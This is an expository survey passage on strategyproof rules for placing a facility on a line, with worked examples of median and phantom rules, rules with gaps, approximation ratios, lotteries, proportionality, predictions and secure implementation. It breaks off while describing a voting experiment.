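Under distance costs, an honest address counts as a vote for the end the resident prefers. A false address either has the same effect or switches the vote to the other end, so nobody gains by lying.

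This is not a min–max rule, because the outcomes of a min–max rule have no gaps. Under a min–max rule, the library also never moves further than a report does, but here it can. If three residents live at 10, 49 and 90, the library goes to 0. If the middle resident reports 51 by mistake, it goes to 100.

If residents can have any single-peaked preferences, a resident can sometimes manipulate the rule. Suppose the three homes are at 10, 40 and 90, and the resident at 40 prefers 100 to 0 because the road to 0 is steep. If this resident honestly reports 40, the library goes to 0. Reporting 60 instead moves it to 100, which the resident prefers.

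Border and Jordan give a similar example on a line that extends in both directions from 0. The library goes to −1 if nobody reports a point above 0, and to +1 otherwise. When it is at −1, everyone lives at 0 or below, so nobody is closer to +1. When it is at +1, a resident can change the outcome only if they are the only one above 0, and that resident prefers +1. The rule is therefore strategyproof under distance costs.

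The rule is not uncompromising, however. If everyone lives at 0, the library goes to −1, below all the residents. Under an uncompromising rule, no resident could move it by reporting a different point above −1, but here a report of 5 moves it to +1. The residents don't gain, because both sites are equally far from 0. A resident at 0 who preferred +1 to −1 would gain, so the rule is no longer strategyproof once preferences can be asymmetric.

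### Where a jump can happen

In both examples the library jumps from one site to another as a report passes their midpoint, and the jump has to happen there. With the other reports fixed, suppose the library is at *c* when one resident reports a point just below *s*, and at a higher point *d* when they report a point just above *s*.

Someone who lives just above *s* gets *d* but could get *c* by reporting a slightly false address, so *d* must be at least as close to *s* as *c* is. Someone who lives just below *s* gets *c* but could get *d* in the same way, so *c* must be at least as close to *s* as *d* is. Both conditions hold only if *s* is halfway between *c* and *d*.

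A council could easily break this condition by accident. Suppose there are three vacant plots, at 5, 45 and 80, and the council finds the median home and then moves down the street to the next plot. With the usual five homes, the median is 30, so the library goes to 5, which is 25 away from the resident at 30. If that resident reports 45, the library goes to 45, only 15 away. The midpoint between the first two plots is 25, but the library does not switch plots until the median reaches 45, so a resident whose home is the median and lies between 25 and 45 has a reason to misreport it.

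With all single-peaked preferences, no switching point is safe, because people who live near it can rank the two sites in either order.

### The complete list under distance costs

Massó and Moreno de Barreda proved that the strategyproof rules under distance costs are the min–max rules and those made by adding jumps of this symmetric kind to them. To add jumps, the council starts with a min–max rule and chooses any number of gaps, stretches of street where it will never build. The gaps cannot overlap, and none of the rule's fixed numbers can lie inside one. The library goes to the point the min–max rule selects or, if that point is inside a gap, to the nearer end of the gap. If the point is exactly at the gap's midpoint, a separate tie-breaking rule chooses between the two ends.

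The vote between 0 and 100 has a single gap, the whole street between those two points. With an odd number of residents, the underlying min–max rule is the ordinary median. In Border and Jordan's example, the underlying rule uses the highest report, limited to the interval from −1 to +1.

The jumps do not break strategyproofness. Let *y* be the point that the min–max rule selects, and consider a resident who lives below *y*. Because the min–max rule is uncompromising, a misreport by this resident can only leave *y* where it is or move it up. If the library is at their home or above it, moving it up does not help them. The library can be below their home only if *y* is in a gap and the library has gone to the lower end. The resident then lives between the lower end and *y*, and is closer to the lower end than to the upper one. Moving *y* up can only leave the library where it is or take it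 to the upper end or beyond, which is farther from their home. The same argument, reversed, covers residents who live above *y*.

The harder half of the theorem shows that there are no other strategyproof rules. Massó and Moreno de Barreda work out the parts of a rule from its outcomes at special sets of reports. The fixed numbers are again the outcomes when each person reports one end of the street or the other. To find the gaps, they have everyone report the same address and move that address along the street. Outside a gap, the rule places the library at the reported address. Inside a gap, it places the library at the lower end until the address passes the midpoint, and then at the upper end.

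Groups cannot manipulate these rules either. Massó and Moreno de Barreda take this from a general result of Barberà, Berga and Moreno, who identified sets of preferences on which any rule that individuals cannot manipulate is also safe from manipulation by groups. Distance costs form one such set.

The way a rule breaks ties can give residents a reason to lie. Suppose the permitted sites are 40 and 60, and the council builds at the one nearer to the higher of two reported homes. If the homes are at 30 and 50, the higher one is exactly halfway between the sites. Suppose the council builds at 60 in this case, but at 40 when both homes are at 50. The resident at 30 could then report 50 and bring the library from 60 to 40. To prevent this, the rule must never switch the library from the upper site to the lower one when any resident's reported home moves up the street.

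The tie-breaking rule can still depend on where the other residents live. With three residents and the ordinary median, a tie at a gap can occur in four ways, depending on how many residents live below, at and above the midpoint. Massó and Moreno de Barreda list six strategyproof ways to settle these four cases without treating residents differently. A council with three gaps could therefore choose among 216 anonymous rules that differ only in how they handle ties.

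### Conditions that rule out jumps

Several extra conditions are each enough to ensure that a strategyproof rule belongs to Moulin's class. One is that the rule be onto, because a rule that can build anywhere has no gaps. Another is that it respect unanimity, which a rule with a gap violates when everyone lives at the same point inside the gap. Border and Jordan used unanimity in place of Moulin's tops-only assumption, and proved that under distance costs a strategyproof rule that respects unanimity must be uncompromising, and therefore a min–max rule.

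Efficiency implies both conditions, so restricting people to distance costs adds no new efficient rules. In particular, the anonymous, efficient and strategyproof rules are still the medians with *n* − 1 phantoms.

Continuity also excludes jumps. If the rule is continuous and the other residents' reports stay fixed, the outcomes that one resident can bring about by changing their report form an interval. Strategyproofness then requires an honest report to lead to the point of that interval nearest the resident's home. The rule is therefore uncompromising, and the proof of Moulin's theorem applies.

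This argument does not depend on how the resident compares points on opposite sides of their home, so it works for any set of single-peaked preferences that allows every point to be somebody's peak, including distance costs. *Optimal Budget Aggregation with Star-Shaped Preferences* (Brandt, Greger and colleagues, 2024) uses continuity in this way to characterise strategyproof rules on any subset of the single-peaked preferences. Its line represents the share of a budget that goes to one of two projects.

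The effect of the tops-only condition, by contrast, depends on which preferences are possible. Weymark's equivalence between this condition and a range without gaps holds when people may have any single-peaked preference, and half of its proof uses an argument that fails under distance costs. Suppose a strategyproof rule can build the library at 40 and at 60 but nowhere in between, and everyone's peak is at 50. If they all prefer 40 to 60, the library must go to 40, and if they all prefer 60, it must go to 60. The peaks are the same but the outcomes differ, so the rule is not tops-only. Under distance costs this cannot happen, because everyone with a peak at 50 is indifferent between the two sites.

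Weymark traces the connection to *A Characterization of Strategy-Proof Social Choice Functions for Economies* (1994), in which Barberà and Jackson described all the strategyproof rules for single-peaked preferences without Moulin's extra assumption. Their description includes rules with gaps, but it does not fully specify how such a rule may choose between the two ends of a gap. Massó and Moreno de Barreda could specify this for distance costs because those preferences are much simpler. Ching proved in *Strategy-Proofness and "Median Voters"* (1998, though Weymark dates it to 1997) that continuity can replace the tops-only condition for all single-peaked preferences.

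| Condition added to strategyproofness | All single-peaked preferences | Distance costs |
|---|---|---|
| None | min–max rules, and rules with gaps that use more than the peaks | min–max rules, with or without symmetric jumps |
| Tops-only | min–max rules | excludes nothing |
| Range is an interval | min–max rules | min–max rules |
| Continuous | min–max rules | min–max rules |
| Onto, unanimous or efficient | min–max rules that can build anywhere | min–max rules that can build anywhere |

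Papers on facility location often quote Moulin's theorem for distance costs, and some leave out the condition that excludes jumps. Aziz, Lam and colleagues (2022) state in *Random Rank* that a rule is anonymous and strategyproof if and only if it is a median with *n* + 1 phantoms. They cite Massó and Moreno de Barreda, whose result for anonymous rules also includes medians with jumps. The omission does not affect the main theorem of *Random Rank*, because its proof uses the version of Moulin's theorem for efficient rules.

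*Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions* (2025) attributes to Moulin a theorem that a rule is strategyproof if and only if it is the median of the *n* reports and *n* + 1 phantoms. The vote between 0 and 100 is a counterexample, and so is a dictatorship, because the statement does not require anonymity. *Equitable Mechanism Design for Facility Location* (2025) states the theorem correctly, with both anonymity and efficiency as conditions.

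*Strategyproof Facility Location Mechanisms on Discrete Trees* (2021) notes that symmetric preferences may allow more strategyproof rules, and credits Border and Jordan with extending Moulin's characterisation to such preferences. Their extension requires unanimity, which holds in the paper's own theorem because that theorem is about onto rules.

### Building only on permitted sites

A council that cannot build everywhere needs a rule with gaps in its range. Walsh (2020), in *Strategy Proof Mechanisms for Facility Location at Limited Locations*, gives the examples of highway exits, places close to bus stops, and empty building lots. The permitted sites can be single points or whole stretches, as when a school must be within 500 metres of a bus stop. Massó and Moreno de Barreda mention a thermostat with only certain settings.

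The remedy is to find the point a generalised median would select and then choose the nearest permitted site. For the five homes and the plots at 5, 45 and 80, the ordinary median is 30, so the library goes to 45. The resident at 20 would prefer 5 but cannot bring the median below 30 by misreporting. With phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, the generalised median is 40, and the library again goes to 45.

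The permitted stretches must include their end points. If the council could build anywhere above 50 but not at 50 itself, no permitted site would be nearest to a median of 50. Massó and Moreno de Barreda prove that the range of any strategyproof rule under distance costs includes such end points.

Walsh breaks ties in a fixed way for each gap, for instance by always choosing the lower site. Walsh cites Massó and Moreno de Barreda for the claim that such rules are the only anonymous, efficient and strategyproof ones when sites are limited. Their theorem allows more rules, because the tie-break may depend on the other residents' homes.

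Efficiency also has to be weaker here, because the facility can be built only on permitted sites. Massó and Moreno de Barreda require only that no other permitted site be at least as good as the chosen one for everyone and better for someone. They state that the strategyproof rules meeting this condition are exactly the rules in their theorem whose range is the whole permitted set.

Ties create an exception to this result, as in the paper's own example. On the scale of the street, the permitted sites are 0, 10, anything from 20 to 80, and 90. Three residents use the ordinary median, and a median of exactly 85, which is equally far from 80 and 90, sends the library to 90. If the homes are at 50, 85 and 85, moving the library to 80 would bring it closer to the resident at 50 and leave it just as far from the other two. The result still holds if efficiency means only that no other permitted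 site is better for everyone.

*Truthful Two-Facility Location with Candidate Locations in Metric Spaces* (2026) shows more directly how little freedom a strategyproof rule has with two residents and a finite list of sites. Suppose the rule builds the library at a site whenever both residents live exactly there. If one of them moves to another address that is still closest to that site, the library must stay there, because otherwise the resident could bring it back by reporting the old address. The same holds if the other resident then moves, so whenever both have the same nearest site, the library goes there. If their nearest sites differ, the library goes to one of those two sites or to a site between them. If it were outside that range, the resident further from it could bring it closer by reporting an address at the other's nearest site.

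All of this relies on distance costs, under which each resident prefers the nearer plot. Suppose instead that a busy road crosses the street at 35, so the resident at 30 prefers the plot at 5 to the one at 45. If the resident reports honestly, the library goes to 45. A report of 20 lowers the median to 20 and moves the library to 5, so the resident gains by lying. Massó and Moreno de Barreda observe that when some sites are unavailable and residents can have any single-peaked preferences, the council must either ask for more than people's peaks or leave someone with a reason to lie.

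Each resident can name a favourite plot instead of an address. A preference that is single-peaked along the street is also single-peaked along the row of plots, because plots get worse in both directions from the favourite. Moulin's theorem also holds when there are only a few sites, so choosing the median of the named plots is strategyproof. The resident at 30 now names 5, so the named plots are 5, 5, 5, 45 and 80, and the library goes to the median, 5.

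Under distance costs, the same five residents would name 5, 5, 45, 45 and 80, and the library would go to 45, as it does when the council moves the median home to the nearest plot. The two methods agree except when there are ties, because replacing every home and phantom with its nearest plot keeps them in the same order, so the middle entry stays in the middle. A resident who lives exactly halfway between two plots has two nearest plots, which is why Walsh does not simply ask people for their nearest site. Apart from ties, every strategyproof rule with jumps is equivalent to a vote among the permitted sites in which the council infers the votes from people's addresses.

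## How well the permitted rules can perform

The average of the reports and the midpoint between the outermost homes are each the best site by some measure, but Moulin's theorems rule out both. How much worse a permitted rule performs depends on what a council wants to minimise.

### No smooth rule is strategyproof

Border and Jordan proved that the only differentiable permitted rules are dictatorships and rules that always choose the same point. A differentiable rule has no corners, so the library's location must either always follow a given resident's report or never follow it.

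Suppose the library follows two residents, at 30 and 60. If the first moves to 20, the library goes to 20. The second resident is now above the library, so if they then move to 70, it stays at 20. But if the second resident moves to 70 first, the library goes to 70 and stays there when the first resident moves to 20. The same two reports would lead to two different sites, so the library can follow at most one resident.

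The others cannot change which resident the library follows. Border and Jordan work on an infinite line, so that resident can report a point far beyond everyone else in either direction. The library goes there, and nobody else's report can move it. So whatever the others report, this resident can bring the library to two different places, which means it must go wherever this resident reports. If the library follows nobody, its location is the same whatever the residents report.

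This excludes every weighted average that gives two or more people any influence, and every smooth compromise between an average and a median.

### Total distance

The council can minimise total distance with a permitted rule, the median. The distances from any site to the homes at 10 and 90 add up to at least 80, because those homes are 80 apart. Likewise, the distances to the homes at 20 and 60 add up to at least 40. So no site can have a total below 120. The median, 30, has a total of exactly 120, because it lies between the homes in each pair and is the fifth resident's home. The average, 42, has a total of 132.

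The argument works for any number of people if we pair the lowest home with the highest, the second lowest with the second highest, and so on. With an even number, nobody is left over, and every site between the two middle homes gives the same total distance. When the sixth resident moves in at 70, any site from 30 to 60 gives a total of 160, so the council can choose among them with a phantom at 45.

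The median is strategyproof for all single-peaked preferences, but it minimises the total cost only if each person's cost is their distance to the library and the council counts everyone's distance equally.

Procaccia and Tennenholtz observe that economists usually judge rules by yes-or-no properties such as efficiency. They propose measuring how much a council gives up to get honest reports. A rule's approximation ratio is its cost divided by the lowest possible cost, in the worst case over all sets of homes. When the cost is total distance, the median has a ratio of 1.

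Other efficient rules can do much worse. If four residents live at 0 and one at 100, building at the highest report gives a total distance of 400 instead of 100. With *n* people, no efficient rule has a ratio above *n* − 1. An efficient rule builds between the two outermost homes, and within that range the total is largest at one of the ends. If that end is a distance *d* from the best site, building there adds at most (*n* − 2)*d* to the best total, which is at least *d*.

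Evenly spread phantoms also reach this limit. With phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, and homes at 0, 0, 0, 0 and 20, the library goes to 20. The total walking distance is 80 and the lowest possible is 20, so the ratio is 4. The extra walking is only 60, but the ratio is large because the residents live close together.

### The longest walk

Placing the facility midway between the outermost homes makes the longest walk as short as possible, 40 in the example. But residents can manipulate this rule, so the council needs another one.

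Any efficient rule has a ratio of at most 2, because it puts the library between the lowest and highest homes. Nobody then walks further than the distance between those homes, which is twice the longest walk from the midpoint. Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no strategyproof rule without lotteries can guarantee a lower ratio.

Suppose a strategyproof rule had a ratio below 2, and two residents live at 0 and 100. The rule puts the library at, say, 60. Now suppose the homes are at 0 and 60. The best site is 30, with a longest walk of 30, so the rule has to keep the longest walk below 60, which means building strictly between the two homes. But the resident at 60 can then report 100, which brings the library to their door, so the rule is not strategyproof.

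The same argument works if the library first goes to any other point at or above 50, and the mirror-image argument works for points below 50. Any additional residents can live at 50 throughout. The proof does not use Moulin's theorem, so it also applies to rules with jumps and rules that treat residents differently.

Every efficient strategyproof rule has a ratio of exactly 2, so the council cannot use the ratio to choose among them. For the five homes, the longest walk is 80 if the council builds at the lowest report, 60 under the median, 50 with evenly spread phantoms and 40 with all four phantoms at 50. The last rule matches the midpoint here, but if the homes ranged from 60 to 100, it would put the library at 60, and the longest walk would be twice the shortest possible.

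*Mechanism Design for Facility Location using Predictions* (2025) objects that this ratio draws attention to cases where everyone lives close together and distances are small. It also considers the smallest utility any resident receives. Suppose a resident's utility is 100 minus their distance from the facility, and there are three homes at 0 and two at 100. The median places the facility at 0, which gives the residents at 100 a utility of 0, whereas the midpoint would give everyone 50.

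With all the phantoms at 50, nobody walks more than 50. In the worst case, the homes are at 50 and 100, the library goes to 50, and the smallest utility is 50. The best site, 75, would raise the smallest utility to 75, so the ratio is 3/2. By this measure, the default at 50 is much better than the median, though both have a ratio of 2 for the longest walk.

### Lotteries

Procaccia and Tennenholtz get the ratio below 2 with a lottery that builds at the lowest report with probability 1/4, at the highest with probability 1/4, and at the midpoint with probability 1/2. Procaccia (2021), in *Restricted Preferences*, calls it the Left-Right-Middle rule. For the five homes, the longest walk is 80 if the library goes to either end and 40 if it goes to the midpoint. The expected longest walk is 60, which is 3/2 of the best possible, and the ratio is the same for any set of homes.

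The lottery is strategyproof in expectation, meaning that nobody can reduce their expected distance by lying. Suppose the resident at 60 reports 100. The upper end moves from 90 to 100, which adds 10 to their walk with probability 1/4. The midpoint moves from 50 to 55, which saves 5 with probability 1/2, so their expected distance does not change.

In general, pushing an end outwards by *d* adds *d*/4 to a resident's expected distance and takes off at most *d*/4. Only someone who lives at an end can pull it inwards, and doing so moves both that end and the midpoint away from their home. The two outermost residents cannot both gain by lying together either, because their distances always add up to at least 80, and to exactly 80 under honest reports.

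No lottery that is strategyproof in expectation has a ratio below 3/2. Suppose two residents live at 40 and 60. Wherever the library goes, their distances add up to at least 20, so one of them, say the resident at 60, has an expected distance of at least 10. Now suppose this resident lives at 80 instead. The library's expected distance from 60 must still be at least 10, or someone who lived at 60 would gain by reporting 80. With homes at 40 and 80, a library at *y* gives a longest walk of 20 + |*y* − 60|, so the expected longest walk is at least 30, which is 3/2 times the best possible value of 20.

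The Left-Right-Middle rule needs a stronger assumption about preferences than the median does, namely that residents care only about their expected distance. Suppose instead that the cost to the resident at 90 is the square of the distance, so that long walks are disproportionately bad. An honest report gives an expected cost of 2,400. Reporting 100 lowers it to 2,237.5, because the gain from a closer midpoint outweighs the added expected cost of a library at 100.

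A resident who knew how the draw would turn out might also lie. If the midpoint were certain to be chosen, the resident at 90 would report 100. A council could avoid this by drawing lots among rules that are each strategyproof, so that honesty is best however the draw turns out. But Barak and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Ex-ante versus Ex-post*, note that no lottery of this kind can beat a ratio of 2 by any fixed amount. For lotteries over phantom rules, this is because two neighbours may live so close together that a randomly placed phantom almost never falls between them, and the library nearly always goes to one of their homes.

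Barak and Talgam-Cohen instead minimise the largest expected distance any resident walks. They flip a coin to decide whether to build at the lowest or the highest report. The resident at 60 then walks 50 or 30, and the resident at 10 walks 0 or 80. Everyone has an expected distance of 40, half the distance between the outermost homes. No other method can make the largest expected distance smaller, because the distances of the two outermost residents always add up to at least 80, so the ratio is 1 by this measure.

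Procaccia and Tennenholtz find the longest walk for each possible draw and then average over the draws. Barak and Talgam-Cohen average each resident's walk first and then take the largest of these averages, which can never give a higher number. The second measure gives a coin flip between 10 and 90 the same score as building at 50, although the coin flip leaves somebody walking 80 for as long as the library stands.

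The Left-Right-Middle rule also has a ratio of 1 by the new measure. The outermost residents have an expected distance of 40, and everyone else has a smaller one. The expected longest walk is also shorter than under the coin flip. The coin flip's advantage is that both rules it chooses between are strategyproof for every single-peaked preference.

The table compares the rules for the five homes. For the lotteries, the total and the longest walk are expected values.

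| Rule | Total distance | Longest walk | Largest expected distance | Is honesty always best? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 140 | 40 | 40 | no |
| Median | 120 | 60 | 60 | yes |
| Evenly spread phantoms | 130 | 50 | 50 | yes |
| Coin flip between the ends | 200 | 80 | 40 | yes, however the draw turns out |
| Left-Right-Middle | 170 | 60 | 40 | only in expected distance |
| A randomly drawn resident's home | 160 | 68 | 48 | yes, however the draw turns out |

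### Squared distance

Minimising the sum of squared distances gives long walks extra weight without depending only on the longest. The best site is then the average of the home locations, and moving the site to *y* raises the sum by *n* times the squared distance from *y* to the average. For the five homes, the sum is 4,280 at the average, 4,300 at 40 and 5,000 at the median. A council that wants to keep this sum low should therefore look for a strategyproof rule that stays close to the average.

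Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2016), in *Truthful Univariate Estimators*, treat this as a statistical problem. Suppose the managers of a building want to set the temperature to the average of what its occupants prefer, and they survey a random sample. Respondents could manipulate the average of the answers by misreporting their preferences. Using the median prevents this, and the loss of accuracy can be modest. If the ideal temperatures follow a normal distribution, the expected squared error of the sample median is about 1.57 times that of the sample average in large samples.

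The median can be a poor estimate of the average when the distribution is lopsided. If 51 per cent of a large town lives at 100 and the rest at 0, the median is 100 and the average is 51. Caragiannis and colleagues look for the phantoms that minimise the worst such error in a large population.

Suppose the library is at *x* and a share *G* of the phantoms lies below it. Since residents and phantoms are almost equally numerous and the library is at the median of them all, a share *G* of the residents must live above it and the rest below. The average is as low as possible if those below live at 0 and those above live only just above *x*, which makes it *Gx*. It is as high as possible if those below live only just below *x* and those above live at 100. The library can therefore miss the average by as much as the larger of

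*x*(1 − *G*) and (100 − *x*)*G*.

At *x* = 50, at least one of these two expressions is 25 or more, whatever *G* is, so no choice of phantoms can guarantee an error below 25. With evenly spread phantoms, *G* is *x*/100, both expressions equal *x*(1 − *x*/100), and the error never exceeds 25. The median has half its phantoms at each end, so *G* is 1/2 all along the street and the error can be as large as 50. On a street of length 1, the worst squared error is 1/16 with evenly spread phantoms and 1/4 with the median.

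Uneven spacing can also reach 25. Half the phantoms must lie on each side of 50, but the share below 25, for instance, can be anything from zero to a third. The guarantee concerns the worst case. Caragiannis and colleagues also compared the two rules on normal distributions cut off at the ends of the street. Evenly spread phantoms did better than the median for most combinations of mean and spread, particularly when people were widely spread out.

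If the distribution is symmetric, the median of an odd number of reports is at least as accurate as any other fixed rank. With an even number, adding a single phantom anywhere does at least as well as always taking the lower middle report or always taking the upper one. Suppose the phantom is below the true average. Compared with taking the lower middle report, adding the phantom can only move the outcome up towards the phantom, and so towards the average. If the phantom is above the average, the same reasoning applies to the upper middle report, and by symmetry the two middle reports are equally accurate.

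Jennings and colleagues derive evenly spread phantoms for a fixed number of residents by assuming that each home is equally likely to be anywhere on the street. Suppose the library is at a phantom at *x*, with *k* of the *n* residents above it. On average, those above live halfway between *x* and 100, and those below live halfway between 0 and *x*. The expected average of all the homes is therefore *x*/2 + 50*k*/*n*. This equals *x* when *x* = 100*k*/*n*, which gives the evenly spread phantoms. Jennings and colleagues prove that, under this assumption, every other onto, anonymous and strategyproof rule has a higher expected sum of squared distances. If homes are more likely in some places than in others, the same calculation gives different phantoms.

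They also solve the problem for other powers of the distance. With power 1, the phantoms go to the two ends and the rule is the median. For five residents, the phantoms are at 20, 40, 60 and 80 with power 2, and at about 39, 47, 53 and 61 with power 4. As the power increases further, they all approach 50. So the more the council cares about long walks, the closer it should put the phantoms to the middle of the street.

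### Proportional rules

Evenly spread phantoms can also be defended as fair. Suppose three residents live at 0 and two at 100. These phantoms put the library at 40, so each group walks 120 in total. If the line instead represents the percentage of a budget that goes to one of two projects, a project that two people in five want to fund fully gets 40 per cent.

A rule is proportional if it builds at the average whenever each person lives at one end of the street or the other. The outcomes in these cases completely determine a strategyproof tops-only rule, so only one strategyproof rule is proportional, and its phantoms are evenly spread. Jennings and colleagues credit the first result of this kind to Freeman, Pennock, Peters and Wortman Vaughan, who studied budgets and assumed that the rule was also anonymous and continuous, though neither assumption is necessary on a line.

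Proportionality applies only when everyone lives at the ends. If three residents live at 0 and two at 50, the average is 20, but evenly spread phantoms put the library at 40, so the three walk 120 in total and the two walk 20. Aziz and colleagues define strong proportionality, which requires the library to be at the average whenever people live in at most two places, wherever those places are.

No strategyproof rule without a lottery has this property. The library would have to go to 25 when two residents live at 0 and 50, and to 50 when they live at 0 and 100. In the first case, the resident at 50 could therefore report 100 and move the library to their own location. The proof that no such rule achieves a ratio below 2 uses the same lie.

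Aziz and colleagues therefore ask for strong proportionality on average. Their Random Rank rule draws a number *k* uniformly from 1 to *n* and builds at the *k*th highest report. With three residents at 0 and two at 50, the library goes to 0 with probability 3/5 and to 50 with probability 2/5. The expected distance is 20 for each resident at 0 and 30 for each resident at 50, so each group's expected total distance is 60.

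Random Rank gives each site the same probability as drawing a resident's name from a hat. But a resident who knew which name would be drawn would want to swap places with that person, whereas under Random Rank swapping would make no difference, because the rule it selects treats everyone alike.

Aziz and colleagues prove that Random Rank is the only strongly proportional lottery over rules that are each anonymous and strategyproof. Any candidate is a median with randomly placed phantoms. Suppose *i* residents live at one point and the other *n* − *i* at a lower one. The library's position then depends on the *i*th lowest of the *n* − 1 phantoms. Strong proportionality must hold wherever the two points are, so this phantom is above 0 with probability at most *i*/*n* and below 100 with probability at most (*n* − *i*)/*n*. These limits add up to 1. Every phantom is above 0 or below 100, and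 one strictly between them would count towards both limits, so each phantom must always be at 0 or 100. This leaves a random choice among ranks, and the limits give each rank probability 1/*n*.

The drawback is that each draw favours one group completely. In the example, the library goes to 0 or 50, never to 20. Aziz and colleagues reduce this problem by building at the average with probability *p* and using Random Rank otherwise. The combination is strategyproof in expectation exactly when *p* is at most 1/2. If one of five residents exaggerates by 10, the average moves 2 towards them, which reduces their expected distance from the library by 2*p*. But Random Rank selects their report with probability 1/5 and then puts the library 10 away from their home, which increases their expected distance by 2(1 − *p*). For *p* up to 1/2, the increase is at least as large as the reduction.

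### Predictions

A council often knows something about where people live before it asks them. *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction* (2025) suggests using historical or environmental data to predict the residents' locations or the best site. In *Learning-Augmented Mechanism Design*, Agrawal, Balkanski and colleagues (2022) assume that the council has a prediction of the best site, which may be wrong. They define a rule's consistency as its approximation ratio when the prediction is right, and its robustness as its approximation ratio when the prediction can be arbitrarily wrong.

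To limit the longest walk, the council can put all *n* − 1 phantoms at the predicted point, which makes it the default. If the prediction is right, that point is the midpoint between the outermost homes and the ratio is 1. If it is wrong, the library is still between the outermost homes, so the ratio is at most 2. No deterministic strategyproof rule can guarantee a ratio below 2, so using the prediction does not worsen the guarantee.

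Phantoms must not depend on residents' reports, so the council has to make its prediction before it collects the reports. If it used this year's reports about the library to predict the best site for next year's playground, a resident might have a reason to lie this year.

A slightly wrong prediction lengthens the longest walk only slightly. Agrawal and colleagues measure the error *η* as the distance between the predicted and true best sites, divided by the lowest possible cost. On the line, the library is never further from the midpoint than the prediction is, so the ratio is at most 1 + *η*. It also never exceeds 2. For the five homes, a prediction of 55 has an error of 5/40 and makes the longest walk 45 instead of 40, a ratio of 1.125. A prediction of 95 sends the library to 90 and gives a ratio of 2.

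For total distance on a line, a prediction cannot help, because the median is already optimal.

*Mechanism Design for Facility Location using Predictions* finds a weakness when performance is measured by the smallest utility. If the prediction is 0 and the homes are at 0 and 100, the library goes to 0 and the resident at 100 gets a utility of zero, so the ratio is unbounded. The paper proposes limiting predictions to a central stretch of the street. If that stretch runs from 25 to 75, the council treats any prediction below 25 as 25 and any above 75 as 75. Nobody then walks more than 75, the smallest utility is at least 2/5 of the best possible, and the ratio for the longest walk is still at most 2.

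This change sometimes makes the council ignore a correct prediction. If everyone lives between 0 and 10, the best site is 5, but the phantoms are at 25, so the library goes to 10. The longest walk is 10 instead of 5, although the smallest utility falls only from 95 to 90.

*Randomized Strategic Facility Location with Predictions* (2024) asks whether lotteries or more detailed predictions allow a better trade-off. A more detailed prediction is right in fewer cases, so the guarantee for correct predictions covers fewer cases and may be easier to improve. For the longest walk on a line, no deterministic strategyproof rule can improve on a ratio of 1 if the prediction is right and 2 if it is wrong. The council can lower the second ratio by tossing a coin between the prediction rule and the Left-Right-Middle rule. This is strategyproof in expectation and gives a ratio of 1.25 if the prediction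 is right and at most 1.75 if it is wrong.

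## Whether people report truthfully in practice

Under a strategyproof rule, no resident can do better than reporting honestly, whatever the neighbours report. Residents may still fail to notice this, and there may be other equilibria, in which some residents misreport and none would gain by changing only their own report.

Suppose the council uses the median and all five residents report 95. The library goes to 95, although all five would prefer 90. If any one resident switches to an honest report, four reports of 95 remain and the library stays at 95, so nobody can gain by changing their report alone. Economists call such a set of reports a Nash equilibrium. With three or more people, any point on the street, even one far from everybody's home, can be the outcome of a Nash equilibrium.

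Every resident in this example is making a poor choice, because reporting 95 is never better than reporting truthfully and would be worse if the neighbours reported differently. But a resident who expects the other four to report 95 loses nothing by reporting 95 too.

The average, which residents can manipulate, doesn't have this problem. Renault and Trannoy showed in 2005 that on a line the average has only one Nash equilibrium when no two people share a peak, as Puppe and Rollmann note in *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (2021). In the example, that equilibrium puts the library at 40.

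### Secure implementation

Saijo, Sjöström and Yamato (2007), in *Secure implementation*, propose a stricter standard. They call a rule securely implementable if truthful reporting is a best reply to whatever others report and every Nash equilibrium leads to the outcome that truthful reports would produce.

Under a strategyproof rule, a set of false reports is an equilibrium exactly when no one would gain by reporting truthfully instead. Saijo and colleagues prove that a strategyproof rule is secure if and only if every such equilibrium gives the same outcome as truthful reports. They call this condition the rectangular property.

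Moving the phantoms inwards reduces the problem but does not remove it. With phantoms at 20, 40, 60 and 80, five reports of 95 are no longer stable, because the resident at 10 can bring the library down to 80 alone. When all five reports are identical, no single resident can move the library if the reports are between 20 and 80, but one can if they are outside that range. With all four phantoms at 50, the range shrinks to the single point 50. Even then, if everyone lives at 90 and reports 50, the library stays at 50, because all five must change their reports to move it. Every anonymous and efficient rule for two or more people has at least one phantom, and if everybody reports a phantom's position, no one person can move the library.

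Saijo and colleagues prove that under any secure rule for single-peaked preferences, even one that treats people differently, the same person always gets their favourite of the possible outcomes. For onto rules, the min–max formula gives a short proof of this.

Suppose everyone lives at 100 but reports some lower point *y*. A secure rule must let at least one of them raise the library alone. Under the min–max formula, the furthest that person *i* can raise it is the number for the set of everyone except *i*. Since someone must be able to raise it for every *y* below 100, this number must be 100 for at least one person, who can therefore bring the library to 100 whatever the others report. By the mirror-image argument, someone can bring it to 0 whatever the others report. These must be the same person, since two different people could otherwise require the library to be at 100 and at 0 at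 once, and that person is a dictator.

The council can't avoid this with a cleverer procedure. If any procedure implements a rule securely, simply asking people for their preferences does too.

Payments do help. Saijo and colleagues consider people whose benefit falls faster and faster as the outcome moves away from their peak, and a council that chooses the point with the highest total benefit. A suitable scheme of payments makes honesty a best reply. It also makes the rule secure, because every false report moves the outcome and leaves the person who makes it worse off. Under the median, most false reports don't change the outcome, which is how the bad equilibria arise.

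### In the laboratory

Strategyproof procedures already had a mixed record in experiments before researchers studied their equilibria. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so bidding one's true value is a best reply whatever the others bid. Yet participants usually bid more than their true value, according to Saijo's (2004) review of the experiments in *Design Science*.

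Cason, Saijo and colleagues then compared two strategyproof procedures with payments in *Secure Implementation Experiments* (2006). One has many Nash equilibria, and the other, the secure procedure, has only one. Participants chose their best strategy at clearly different rates in the two, and Saijo reports that the secure procedure worked and the other did not. The result supports secure implementation, but it doesn't show that people in the insecure procedure had settled into a bad equilibrium. They may have had less reason to care, since in that procedure a lie often doesn't lower the liar's payoff.

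Puppe and Rollmann tested the median against the average. In 2015 they put 120 participants in Karlsruhe into 24 fixed groups of five, and each group voted on how to split 100 units of money among three projects. Each participant had an ideal split and earned 200 points if the group's decision matched it. The payoff dropped steeply with distance from the ideal, to about 14 points at worst. Half the groups used the average of the proposed splits. The others used the median proposal for each project, rescaled so that the three amounts added up to 100. For each of three sets of ideal splits, a group voted five times without members knowing one another's ideals and three times with them knowing.

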